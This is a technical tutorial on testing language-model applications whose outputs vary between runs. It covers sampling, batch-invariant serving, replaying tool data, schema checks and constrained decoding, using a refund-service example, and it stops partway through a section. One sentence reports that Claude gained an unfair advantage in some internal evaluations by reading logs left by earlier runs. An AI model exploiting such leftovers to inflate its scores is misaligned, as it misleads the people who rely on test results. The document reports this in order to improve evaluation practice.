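# Building automated tests for AI outputs that vary between runs

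## What an evaluation harness does when outputs vary

An evaluation harness is software that sends chosen inputs to an AI system, checks the outputs and reports a verdict. Like other automated tests, it helps developers find faults before customers do and notice when a change has made something worse. The usual automated test runs code on a known input and compares the result with a stored answer. This works because ordinary code nearly always returns the same output for the same input. A large language model, an AI system that writes text in reply to text, often does not. Two identical requests can produce replies that differ in wording, and sometimes in the decision they give. A harness for such a system therefore has to run the same input several times, accept every good reply however the model phrases it, and report how often bad ones occur.

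### How a language model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It uses the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax formula turns those scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software around the model picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. This loop stops when the model produces an end-of-text token or the output reaches a maximum length, according to *Lec 10*, Columbia University lecture notes on text generation.

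The variation enters at the picking step. Under greedy decoding the software always takes the most probable token. Under sampling it draws one at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Temperature, usually written T, controls how random the draw is. The software divides each score x by T before it applies the softmax:

P(token i) = exp(xᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ / T)

Bhayani's *How LLMs Really Work* gives a toy example with a vocabulary of four words that might follow "The quick brown fox". The scores and the T = 1 column are his, and the other two columns follow from the formula.

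| Next word | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jumps | 8.3 | 99.0% | 90.7% | 73.0% |
| leaped | 6.0 | 1.0% | 9.1% | 23.1% |
| sat | 2.1 | under 0.01% | 0.18% | 3.3% |
| sleeps | −1.5 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0.5% |

At T = 1, about one run in eleven continues with "leaped", and the rest of the output depends on that word. As T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding, although even at zero a model on a large shared service can give different outputs. Temperature changes only the spread of the outputs and, as Raschka points out, sampling settings cannot add factual knowledge or reasoning ability, so a low temperature may make a wrong answer more repeatable.

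Small chances of divergence add up quickly over a sentence. If a model has a 90% chance of matching each token in a stored twenty-token sentence, it has about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of reproducing the whole sentence.

### A refund service

Consider an online shop that uses a language model to handle complaints. The service reads a customer's message and the order record. It returns a decision (refund, refuse, or pass to a person), an amount, and a one-sentence reason. A customer writes that one item in an £80 order arrived damaged. The record shows that the item cost £30, and the shop's policy is to refund the price of damaged goods. Three runs on this one message might give:

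| Decision | Amount | Reason | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| refund | £30.00 | The lamp arrived broken, so we are refunding its price. | yes |
| refund | £30.00 | We're sorry about the damage to your lamp and will return the £30 you paid for it. | yes |
| refund | £80.00 | Your order arrived damaged, so we are refunding it in full. | no |

Suppose a developer stores the first output and writes a test that requires an exact match. The second and third outputs both fail, so a rephrased apology and a £50 overpayment produce the same result. If the developer runs the test once and gets the first output again, the test passes, but the developer has learned almost nothing about how often the shop will overpay.

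Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications*, trace the difficulty to the open-ended output space. The same input can have many valid replies, so an assertion of the form "expected == actual" can reject a valid one. Strict matching causes trouble even with plain numbers. In *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's engineers report that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. One fault they found was a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after they fixed that and other bugs and gave the same model a less restrictive program to work in. Because they made several changes together, the share of the gain due to rounding is unknown.

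### The parts of a harness

A harness consists of cases, a runner, checks, aggregation, a verdict and a stored record. Anthropic calls a case a "task", a run a "trial", and a check or group of checks a "grader".

A case is one test input and the checks that its output must meet. For the damaged lamp, the input is the customer's message and the order record. The checks require that the decision is "refund", that the amount is £30.00, and that the reason mentions the damage and promises nothing further. Anthropic also recommends writing a reference solution, which is a known good output that should meet every check. If the reference solution fails, the case is faulty.

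The runner sends the input to the service and collects the output. Each execution is a run, and the runner makes many runs, say twenty, from the same starting state. Data left by an earlier run can easily change that state. If the first run records a £30 refund on the order, the second run starts with an order that has already been refunded, and the correct reply becomes a refusal. Leftover data can also raise scores. In some of Anthropic's internal evaluations, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the log of file changes from earlier runs.

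The harness then checks each output. A line of code can compare the amount with £30.00. Checking the reason requires something closer to judgement, so a harness can use a person or a model grader, which is a language model that judges another model's output against written criteria. Anthropic advises using code where possible, model graders where necessary, and people sparingly, for validation.

Well-built checks can still be too loose. Anthropic's sample case for a refund agent caps the payment at 100. This is a reasonable guard against disasters, but the £80 refund for a £30 lamp would still pass. Checks can also use the wrong evidence. A flight-booking agent may end with "Your flight has been booked" when the database holds no reservation, so Anthropic distinguishes the record of what the agent did and wrote from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. If the refund service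 triggers payments itself, one of its checks should read the payment ledger.

Aggregation turns the judgements into totals. Suppose 17 of the 20 runs refund £30 with a sound reason, two refund £80, and one passes the customer to a person even though the record settles the matter. The observed pass rate, the share of runs that met the checks, is 85%. Counting the failures by kind is also useful, because each £80 refund costs the shop an extra £50, while a needless handover takes a few minutes of somebody's time.

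The harness reaches a verdict by comparing the totals with a requirement the shop set beforehand, perhaps that 95% of runs be acceptable. An observed 85% falls short, but twenty runs is a small sample, so the verdict should account for chance.

The stored record contains the input, the prompt, the model version, the temperature, every output and the result of every check. Anthropic's engineers regularly read such records because a run can fail either when the service makes a mistake or when a check rejects a valid answer. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, give another reason to keep them: to reproduce a failure in a system that samples its outputs, developers must control, replay or at least log the random elements of the run, and current testing frameworks give them little help.

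### Testing the code around the model

Much of the refund service is ordinary code that fetches the order record, builds the prompt, parses the reply, rejects it if a field is missing and sends the amount to the payment system. Ma and colleagues divide applications like this into three layers: a system shell (interfaces, parsing, retries), a prompt orchestration layer that assembles the model's input, and the model with its decoding settings. Established testing methods work unchanged on the shell. Layers closer to the model behave less predictably and take more resources to test.

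Developers can test the ordinary code exactly if they replace the model with a stand-in that returns a fixed reply. The technique is much older than language models. Meszaros (2007), discussing software tests in general, describes "test stubs" that force a program down paths it might not otherwise take. A responder stub feeds in valid values, and a saboteur stub feeds in errors. Toolkits for building on language models now include both. LangChain offers a fake chat model that takes a list of scripted replies and returns one per call, which makes tests fast, free and repeatable. Pydantic's *Testing*, written for a rival toolkit, recommends a stand-in for the same reasons, along with a setting that blocks accidental calls to a real model.

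For the refund service, a developer might script the £80 reply and assert that the code stops any payment above the price of the damaged item. A second script could give the amount in words, as "thirty pounds", to check whether the parser handles it, and a third could simulate a timeout. Each test has one right result and needs one run.

Developers often neglect this work. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examined ten widely used open-source agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions. (The paper uses "harness" for the agent's own code, not for testing software.) On average, about 22% of the lines of code and 32% of the branches depended on the model's output. The projects' existing tests ran 44% of those lines and caught only 34% of the small artificial faults that the researchers planted in that code.

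All ten projects already used stand-ins, so having one is not enough. The coding agent Kimi Code did best, with tests that ran 93% of its lines and caught 71% of the planted faults. Xiong and colleagues read those tests and found reusable helpers that build valid fake replies for different situations, and scripted models that play out whole interactions. The general-purpose agent OpenClaw also had plenty of stand-ins, but its developers had assembled them ad hoc, and its tests ran 57% of its lines. Two projects are a weak basis for comparison, but the difference between them fits another of the study's results. In a sample of 700 branch conditions that depended on model output, tests exercised every outcome for 38% of the conditions that handle tool calls, where the format is explicit, but for only 18% of those that handle error recovery. These gaps hide real defects, and a test generator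 that the researchers built for this kind of code found 122 bugs in the agents, 88 of them previously unknown.

However, a test that uses a stand-in can miss faults in the prompt. Suppose a bug drops the item's price from the prompt, so that the real model would receive only the £80 total. The stand-in still returns its scripted £30 reply, and the test passes unless it also inspects the prompt. Ma and colleagues warn about this kind of fault, in which an error in one layer shows up as odd behaviour in another. A scripted £80 reply tests how the code handles an overpayment, but it can't measure how often the model proposes one.

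In conventional software, that loss hardly matters. The AI Alliance's *Testing Problems Caused by Generative AI Nondeterminism* describes the unpredictable parts of older programs, such as random identifiers and database lookups, as usually peripheral to the core logic, so a tester can replace them and still test that logic. In the refund service, however, the unpredictable part makes the decision. For this reason, Akka's *Testing the agent* separates exact tests, which use known model output to check the agent's logic and the components around it, from evaluations of the quality of the model's varying behaviour. Those evaluations need the real model and repeated runs.

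### From equality to frequency

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, puts the change in two formulas. A traditional test asserts

f(x) = y,

where x is the input and y the stored answer. A test of a varying system asserts

P[f(x) ⊨ φ] ≥ θ,

which reads: the probability that the output for x satisfies the requirement φ is at least θ. To apply it, a tester needs an evaluator, a function E(x, o) that returns 1 if output o is acceptable for input x and 0 if it is not. The average of E over n runs estimates the probability on the left. For the damaged lamp, E returns 1 for both £30 refunds and 0 for the £80 one, and θ is the shop's 95%.

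When outputs vary, a test has to check whether acceptable outputs occur often enough, instead of whether one output equals a stored answer. A single failure doesn't prove that the service has broken its requirement, because a service that meets a 95% standard may still fail one run in twenty. A single success is even weaker evidence that the service meets the standard. Bhardwaj imagines an agent that routes customer-support tickets correctly 93% of the time until a silent model update lowers its accuracy to 71%. If every ticket has about a 71% chance of being routed correctly, a test that runs one ticket once will still pass seven times in ten after the update.

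Somebody also has to choose θ, which the mathematics doesn't determine. The shop might accept a needless handover in one run out of twenty but want overpayments to be far rarer. The two failures would then need separate checks with separate thresholds.

### Judging outputs without a single right answer

All of this assumes that E exists. Software testers call a procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour a test oracle, and the difficulty of obtaining one the oracle problem. The problem is older than language models. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term "test oracle" to 1978 and defines two properties of oracles. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. In general, no oracle can be both sound and complete.

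A check that requires one exact string accepts only correct outputs, provided the stored answer is right, but it rejects many other correct ones, such as the second £30 refund. A check that looks only for the decision "refund" accepts every good output in the lamp case, but it also accepts the incorrect £80 refund. Most of the skill in writing checks is in finding one that is looser than the first and stricter than the second.

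Testers have long had partial substitutes for a full oracle. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) explains several of them using a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. An assertion states a condition that any correct output must meet, such as that a year reported as a leap year must be divisible by 4. A metamorphic relation compares related runs. For example, running the function twice on the same year should give the same answer. Differential testing gives the same input to two programs that should agree. The assertion carries over directly to the refund service, where no refund should exceed the order total. The repeated-run relation needs to be loosened so that the decision and the amount should still match between runs, but the wording of the reason may change.

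Correctness for a language model is often what Huo and colleagues call "distributional rather than point-valued", and what counts as acceptable may depend on the context and the reader. The refund service is designed to limit this variability. Its decision has three permitted values and its amount follows from the order record and the policy, so only the reason is open-ended.

Mughal and Bilal would ask what could be cited to defend any verdict on that reason. They reviewed 83 studies in which language models write or act as oracles for ordinary software, and in just over half of them the verdict rested on no written specification. If a model grader rejects a refund reason because it contradicts the shop's policy, the shop can point to the policy. If the grader has no criteria and rejects the reason based on its training alone, the shop has much less to point to, even if the two verdicts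 look identical. A bad policy document can still be a worse authority than a good reference program. Mughal and Bilal acknowledge that their ranking is a conceptual argument, and they did not measure error rates.

Barr and colleagues observe that when no automatic oracle is adequate, the last source of judgement is a person who knows the informal expectations. People also disagree, so Anthropic's standard for a test case is that two experts in the subject, working separately, should reach the same pass or fail verdict. The damaged lamp case meets that standard only if the policy is complete. If the customer also paid £4.99 for delivery and the policy doesn't mention postage, one expert will accept £30.00, the other will insist on £34.99, and running the test more times won't settle which of them is right.

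## Where the variation comes from and how much can be removed

Two runs of the refund service on the same message can differ for several reasons. The software may draw different tokens at random, the hardware may round the model's scores differently, or the order system may return different data. The provider may also have changed the model, or the software that runs it, without telling anyone. A developer who runs an open model on their own machines can remove almost all of this variation. A customer of a commercial API (a provider's interface for calling its models over the internet) can remove much less, and can no longer set the temperature on many recent models.

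### Random sampling

Random sampling is the most familiar source of variation, and developers used to remove it by setting the temperature to zero. The largest providers have been withdrawing that option. From Claude Opus 4.7 on, Anthropic's API returns an error if a request changes the temperature from its default, or changes top_p or top_k, which restrict sampling to the more probable tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit all three settings for Claude Fable 5.2. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a page for customers who use the previous version through Amazon, lists 1.0 as the only temperature the service accepts.

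GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol don't support temperature or top_p either, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*. They also don't return logprobs (the log-probabilities of the tokens), which would show a developer how close the model came to writing something else.

Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore the sampling settings, and Google has announced that future generations will return an error if they are set. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* describes the same behaviour and suggests controlling determinism with the thinking level and a response schema. A schema can guarantee that the refund amount is a number, but the amount could still be £30 in one run and £80 in another.

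An ignored temperature setting causes more trouble in testing than a rejected one, because the developer may still believe the temperature is zero. Whether the setting is ignored or rejected can depend on the route a request takes. Anthropic's own API rejects a non-default temperature for Claude Sonnet 5. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards requests to many companies' models, ignores the setting for the same model.

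Open models and some older hosted ones still accept a temperature of zero. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes responses at that setting as only "mostly deterministic", and Anthropic says the setting "never guaranteed identical outputs" on its earlier models.

### Why temperature zero does not fix the output

At temperature zero the software always picks the highest-scoring token, so if the same input produces different outputs, the scores must have changed. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this change to a combination of rounding and server traffic.

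Computers store most numbers in a floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Because of this rounding, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 1230, 4 and 4. From left to right, it gets 1234, which rounds to 1230, and adding the last 4 gives 1230 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 8 and then 1238, which rounds to 1240. Thinking Machines added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all very close to the true answer of zero. A language model adds up thousands of products to calculate each score, so the order of addition can change the score.

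The order of addition depends on how the server divides the work. A server processes requests in batches, and a graphics processor (GPU) has many cores that work at the same time. In a large batch, each core can compute a whole sum. In a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the software may split one sum between several cores and then combine their subtotals. In the example above, a single core adding from left to right returns 1230. If one core holds the 1230 while another adds 4 and 4, combining their subtotals gives 1240.

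The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service. The same request might share a GPU with two others at four in the morning and two hundred at noon, and its token scores would differ slightly. Usually the highest-scoring token stays the same, so the difference has no effect. But if the top two tokens have almost the same score, the difference can swap their order. The model then continues from different text, and everything after that point can change.

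A customer sees outputs vary because they depend on the other requests the server is processing at the same time, which the customer can't reproduce. Given exactly the same set of simultaneous requests, the server produces the same outputs. Servers that use processors other than GPUs have the same problem. Thinking Machines found that a language model generating text normally uses none of the GPU operations whose results change with the order in which parallel cores finish, so that common explanation for the variation doesn't usually apply. When they repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, every result matched to the last bit.

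### Batch-invariant serving

If the order of addition never depended on the batch size, a change in traffic could not change the scores. Thinking Machines call this property batch invariance. To achieve it, they rewrote the GPU programs (kernels) for the three operations that add up long lists of numbers: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention (the step in which the model relates each token to the ones before it). Attention was the hardest to rewrite. Ordinary software might split a text of 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250, and into a different number of pieces when the load changes. The new version always cuts pieces of 256 tokens, so the same text makes three full pieces and one of 232 at any load.

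Thinking Machines tested the batch-invariant kernels on Qwen3-235B, a large open model, with the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". With the ordinary kernels and a temperature of zero, 1,000 completions of 1,000 tokens each included 80 distinct versions. The most common version appeared 78 times, so an exact-match test using it as the expected output would have rejected the other 922 completions. All the completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, they diverged, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of the city. With the batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical.

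A refund reply contains one decision, one amount and one sentence, so it may well vary less than a long biography. But outputs can diverge wherever two candidate tokens are nearly tied, and a single prompt about a physicist can't show how often that happens in refund decisions. Many current models also write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which gives small differences more text in which to grow.

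Making outputs repeatable slows the model down. Thinking Machines measured the slowdown on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with one GPU and vLLM, a widely used open program for serving language models. Ordinary vLLM took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 outputs of about 100 tokens. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds and an improved one took 42, about 60% longer than ordinary vLLM. These figures date from September 2025, when the kernels had received little optimisation, and the slowdown may differ for the much larger model in the Feynman experiment. A developer who uses vLLM or its rival SGLang should check the documentation for a deterministic or batch-invariant mode that supports their exact version, model and GPU, then confirm that it works by repeating a request under varying load. A team could use the slower mode only for testing, but the tests would then miss any near-ties between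 tokens that are resolved differently in production.

Batch invariance doesn't guarantee the same result on a different GPU or with a different version of the software. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) varied the batch size and the number and type of GPUs, using greedy decoding and a 16-bit number format called bfloat16. The accuracy of one small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, varied by up to 9%, and the length of its responses by up to 9,000 tokens, because rounding differences in the early tokens led to different chains of reasoning. Their remedy, LayerCast, stores weights in 16 bits to save memory but does the arithmetic in 32. The extra digits shrink the rounding errors, so fewer near-ties should flip, although some still can. A 9% drop in accuracy would look like a serious regression,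 so a before-and-after comparison should use the same hardware throughout.

With the settings held constant, the effect is smaller. In *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran 6,596 versions of 902 school-level maths questions twice with greedy decoding. They used Gemma-3 4B, GPT-4.1-Mini, and Qwen-3 8B with its thinking mode on and off. Between runs, 1.2% to 2.3% of outcomes switched between right and wrong. The changes roughly cancelled out, so accuracy did not shift systematically. In a harness that runs each of 500 cases once, a 2% rate would mean about ten changed verdicts between two runs of the same code. The overall pass rate would hardly move, but a developer who looked at those ten cases could easily blame the latest prompt edit.

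### Tools and retrieved data

The refund service also depends on data from outside the model. It reads an order record, and a larger version might search the shop's policy pages or check a parcel's delivery status with the courier. Any of this data can change between runs. The correct decision can also depend on the date. If the policy allows refunds for 30 days and the test order is 28 days old when the developer writes the case, the correct decision will change three days later.

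To remove this variation, a developer can record the tool responses once and replay them, with the clock set to the date of the recording. The test still runs the real model, unlike tests of ordinary code that use a fake one. Because the model generates its own search terms, a run may need a response that wasn't recorded. The harness should then mark the run as invalid rather than fetch live data, which would bring the variation back.

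The list of tools can also change. Some applications load tool descriptions from a remote server, and the model reads those descriptions as part of its input. On Claude Fable 5.2, a request can fail if the list changes during a conversation, so Anthropic advises developers who don't pin the list to test for this before switching to the model.

### Changes behind the same name

Providers often offer aliases, which are model names they can later point at a different model. Google pointed the alias gemini-flash-latest at Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May 2026, according to Tech Dev Notes (2026). Anyone using the alias got a new model that day without changing their code. The name gpt-5.6 sends requests to gpt-5.6-sol, one of three models in its family, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. A model's name doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias. For example, claude-opus-5 looks like an alias because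 it has no date, but Anthropic documents it as a fixed model ID.

The model that answers can also differ from the one requested. Claude Fable 5.2 has safety classifiers that sometimes decline a request, and developers can have Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5 answer those requests instead. If the test harness doesn't record which model replied, it will mix the results of two models.

A developer who deliberately switches models can easily overlook a change in default settings. The effort setting controls how deeply a Claude model reasons. If a request leaves it out, Claude Opus 5.5 uses medium effort and Claude Fable 5.2 uses high. The request succeeds on both, so the developer sees the difference only in cost, speed and results.

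A fixed model ID prevents some of these surprises for as long as the provider keeps the model running. Google shut down a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in May 2026, while AWS lists September 2027 as the earliest end-of-life date for Claude Fable 5.1. Even with a fixed ID, the customer can't control the provider's hardware or serving software, although regularly rerunning the same tests may detect a change there. Serving software can also change between runs when researchers run their own models. Faghih and colleagues left Llama 3.1 8B out of their rerun because its original answers came from a different version of the serving software, so a second run would have mixed the effect of the new version with ordinary variation between runs.

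### Reducing the variation and measuring the rest

A developer can combine these measures into a short procedure:

1. Pin everything that has a version, including the model ID, the prompt, the tool definitions and the code libraries. For a self-hosted model, also pin the serving software, the number format, and the type and number of GPUs.
2. Log every setting with every run, including the ones left at their defaults. Record both the model name in the request and the name that the API returns. If a gateway forwards the requests, find out which settings it ignores.
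3. Freeze the tool responses and the clock.
4. Repeat one input, perhaps 50 times, and spread the runs over the day so that the load on the server varies. Turn off any cache that stores whole replies, or the later runs will be copies of the first.

The developer should compare the decision, the amount and the wording separately. Suppose 50 runs of the damaged lamp case all return "refund" and £30.00 but give 34 different reasons, so that only the wording still varies. If the developer then reconnects the live order system and six of the next 50 runs refuse the refund, the data is probably the cause. On a hosted model without a temperature setting, no setting will remove the effect of random sampling from the 50 runs, so the developer has to measure it.

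### What a frozen output hides

Suppose the shop moves to its own server, sets the temperature to zero and installs batch-invariant kernels. The service now gives the same reply to the lamp message every time, so if one run refunds £80, they all will. This helps an engineer reproduce a fault, but the agreement between runs is no evidence that £80 is the right amount.

Removing the variation also hides how close the model came to a different answer. If one token has a 51% probability and the only alternative has 49%, greedy decoding picks the first every time, just as it would at 99%. A team that plans to use sampling in production should therefore test with sampling on, since repeated runs would distinguish a near tie from a strong preference.

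Real customers won't send the exact message in the test, either. One will write that the lamp "arrived broken" and another that it "turned up smashed". In the experiments by Faghih and colleagues, rewording a question changed the result more often than rerunning it did. With greedy decoding, two runs of the same wording differed in correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases, while two wordings with the same meaning differed in up to 16.4%. Those figures come from different samples of questions, but in a controlled comparison at a temperature of 0.7, two wordings still disagreed more often than two samples of one wording in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the rates were 17.2% for two wordings and 6.6% for two samples of one wording.

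The median model failed at least one rewording of 18% of the school maths questions it had answered correctly in their original form. A test that used only the original wording would have counted them all as successes.

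## Checking the type and structure of a response

A test harness has to find a refund amount in a response before it can check whether the amount is correct. A type check tests whether an output has the required format, fields and data types. Ordinary code can do this in milliseconds. Type checks also make later failures easier to interpret, because comparing the amount with the expected £30.00 gives a misleading result when the response contains no amount.

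### The order of the checks

The harness should run five checks on each response and stop at the first one that fails:

1. Did the call finish, or did the model refuse or run out of tokens?
2. Does the response contain the expected kind of content, such as a block of text?
3. Does the text parse? Most services ask for JSON, a text format that stores data as named fields, and a parser either reads it or reports an error.
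4. Does the parsed data match the schema, which lists the permitted fields and their types?
5. Do the fields agree with one another?

A refused or unfinished call can look like a success. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, a refusal returns status code 200, the usual code for success, and only the `stop_reason` field shows the refusal. The same field shows when a reply has reached its token limit. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* describes a separate refusal field, and its sample code checks for truncation, refusals and content-filter interruptions before parsing the reply.

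If the harness parsed a reply before checking whether it was truncated, it would record a truncated reply as "invalid JSON". A developer might then waste time rewriting the prompt instead of raising the token limit.

Parsing can fail on answers that are otherwise correct. In *When Correct Isn't Usable*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) gave models school-level maths problems and a short, hand-written instruction to reply in JSON. GPT-4o solved 95.7% of the problems and Gemma 2-9B solved 88.4%, but a strict parser rejected every reply from both models because they had wrapped the JSON in markdown fences, the rows of backticks that mark a block of code. If the production code strips these fences, the test harness should use the same code and count how often it strips them.

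### A schema for the refund service

JSON Schema is the standard language for describing JSON data. This schema covers the refund service:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "decision": {"type": "string", "enum": ["refund", "refuse", "handover"]},
    "amount": {"type": "number"},
    "reason": {"type": "string"}
  },
  "required": ["decision", "amount", "reason"],
  "additionalProperties": false
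}
```

The enum line lists the three permitted decisions, where "handover" means passing the customer to a person. The last two lines make every field required and forbid any others. The schema doesn't connect the decision with the amount, so the fifth check needs a separate rule that the amount must be above zero for a refund and zero otherwise.

Here are four faulty responses to the customer with the damaged lamp:

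| Fault | Response | Fails at | What lenient code might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount sent as text | `{"decision": "refund", "amount": "30.00", "reason": "The lamp arrived broken."}` | Schema | Convert the text to a number |
| Amount missing | `{"decision": "refund", "reason": "The lamp arrived broken."}` | Schema | Fill in a default of 0.00 |
| Reply cut off | `{"decision": "refund", "amount": 30.00, "reason": "The lamp arr` | Call finished | Add the missing quote and bracket |
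| Fields disagree | `{"decision": "refuse", "amount": 30.00, "reason": "We are refunding your lamp."}` | Agreement | Pay £30 or nothing, depending on which field it reads |

The missing refund amount could do the most damage. Programmers often give a field a default value so that their code doesn't crash, and here a default of zero turns a malformed reply into a well-formed refund of £0.00. The customer receives an email promising a refund, no money arrives, and the logs contain no error. The harness should therefore validate the raw reply before any code fills in defaults.

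Converting "30.00" to a number is harmless, but "1.200" means 1.2 in Britain and 1,200 in Germany. A team may accept such conversions in production, but it should still count them, since a sudden rise suggests that the prompt or the model has changed.

JSON Schema's anyOf keyword, which allows alternative structures, can express the rule that links the decision with the amount. But OpenAI doesn't accept anyOf at the top level of a schema, so the shop would have to wrap the whole reply in an extra field. Two lines of ordinary code can check the same rule with any provider.

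The £80 refund for a £30 lamp passes all five checks. It has a permitted decision, a numerical amount and a reason that fits both.

### When the response changes shape

A type check can start to fail even when the model's answer is fine. Anthropic's API returns a response as a list of content blocks, each labelled with a type such as text. Many developers wrote code that reads the first block as the reply (`content[0].text`). This worked on Claude Opus 4.8, which reasons in a separate block only if a developer asks it to.

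By default, Claude Opus 5's responses can begin with one or more thinking blocks. Anthropic warns in its migration guide that code that reads the first block as text breaks when this happens. The thinking blocks are also empty unless the developer requests a summary, so their purpose may not be obvious to a programmer who prints the response. Anthropic recommends selecting blocks by type, regardless of their position.

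The same change can also cut replies short. The max_tokens setting limits the thinking and the reply together, so a limit that was more than enough on Opus 4.8 may leave too little room for the reply on Opus 5. Turning thinking off restores the old response structure, but Anthropic notes that the model may then occasionally write tool calls as plain text or leave internal tags in its visible output.

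Tests that replace the model with scripted replies won't catch a change in the type or structure of its responses if the scripted replies still have the old format. When a team switches models, it should record a few real responses from the new one and rebuild the scripted replies from them.

### Constrained decoding

Checks find malformed output after the model has produced it. Constrained decoding prevents most of it by blocking tokens that would break the required format. The software turns the schema into a grammar, which is a set of rules about what text may come next. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, describe a loop that runs once for every token:

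1. Update the position in the grammar from the output so far.
2. Build a mask that marks each token in the vocabulary as allowed or blocked.
3. Run the model to get its usual scores.
4. Discard the blocked tokens and pick one of the rest.
5. Append that token, or stop if it is the end-of-text token.

In the refund service, the reply must start with an opening brace. After `"decision": "`, the model can only begin one of the three permitted words. The end-of-text token stays blocked until the model has written the closing brace.

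Suppose that the model has just written `"amount": ` and would continue with these probabilities (the figures are invented):

| Next token | Unconstrained | Allowed? | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 45% | yes | 75% |
| 80 | 15% | yes | 25% |
| " (opens a text value) | 30% | no | 0% |
| £ | 10% | no | 0% |

The constraint removes every malformed amount, and the share of runs that are both well formed and correct rises from 45% to 75%. Some runs still give a refund of £80, because 80 is as valid a number as 30. The constraint may also have reduced the share of runs that give the right sum in any format. If all the blocked replies would have said £30, that share was 85% without the constraint and is 75% with it.

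Geng and colleagues give a similar hypothetical example. A model is about to write "89,000", but the comma is blocked, so it generates another digit instead and produces "890000".

Building the mask takes time, but the software can save time where the grammar allows only one continuation, as with the field names in the refund schema, by inserting that text without running the model. In tests on a set of function-call schemas, Geng and colleagues measured a median of 15.4 milliseconds per token for the unconstrained model. Guidance, a framework that uses this shortcut, took 6.4 milliseconds, and Outlines, another framework, took 30.3. Outlines also needed about 3.5 seconds to prepare each schema. Hosted services prepare schemas too. Anthropic compiles a schema on its first use and keeps the result for 24 hours after its last use, so a harness that measures response times should ignore the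 first run.

### What the guarantee leaves open

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all offer to make replies match a schema. OpenAI says this means developers no longer need to validate badly formatted replies or retry them. However, a refusal or a truncated reply can still break the schema.

Anthropic adds the exception that the model may return an enum value with different capitalisation, usually in a word that follows a space. If the shop had called its third decision "pass to a person", it might receive "pass to a Person", with no error. Using single lower-case words makes this less likely, and ignoring case when comparing the values removes the problem.

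Each provider also supports only part of JSON Schema. Google's *Structured outputs* warns that the API may reject very large or deeply nested schemas, without giving a figure. Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* announced support for numerical limits and for recursive schemas, in which a structure can contain copies of itself. The current limits compare as follows:

| Feature | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
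|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum and maximum for numbers | No | Yes, except on fine-tuned models | Yes |
| Limits on list length | Only a minimum of 0 or 1 | Yes, except on fine-tuned models | Yes |
| Optional fields | Up to 24 per request | None, but a field may hold null | Yes |
| Fields not named in the schema | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed if the schema permits them |
| Recursive schemas | No | Yes | Yes |
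| Size | 16 fields with alternative types; 180 seconds to compile | 5,000 fields, 10 levels, 1,000 enum values | No published figure |

A schema that works with one provider may fail with another that doesn't support all of its features. Anthropic's and OpenAI's APIs return an error for an unsupported feature, but client libraries can hide the problem. Most of Anthropic's helper functions remove an unsupported limit from the schema and add it to the field's description, where the model may not follow it. Only some helpers then check the reply against the original schema. In TypeScript, `zodOutputFormat()` enforces a minimum this way and `jsonSchemaOutputFormat()` doesn't, so whether a refund of minus £30 passes could depend on which function the programmer chose. A test harness avoids this inconsistency by validating every reply against the full schema itself.

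A fixed format can also force the model to answer when no answer makes sense. OpenAI warns that the model may invent values when the input is unrelated to the schema. If a customer asks about opening hours, the refund service still has to return a decision and an amount. It can safely return "handover" with an amount of zero, provided the prompt explains when to do so.

### How well the frameworks follow real schemas

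Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 schemas, most of them from public code on GitHub and the rest from sources such as function definitions and system configuration files. They set aside the smallest and largest GitHub schemas as too easy or too hard, and tested constrained decoding on the other 8,950. They compared four open frameworks (Guidance, Outlines, llama.cpp and XGrammar) with OpenAI's and Google's services. A schema counted as declared if the framework accepted it without an error, and as empirically covered if the output then matched it. The compliance rate is the number of empirically covered schemas divided by the number declared, and it estimates how far a developer can trust a framework that has accepted a schema.

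The open frameworks all ran the same very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, once per schema. The table gives empirical coverage for four of the benchmark's collections:

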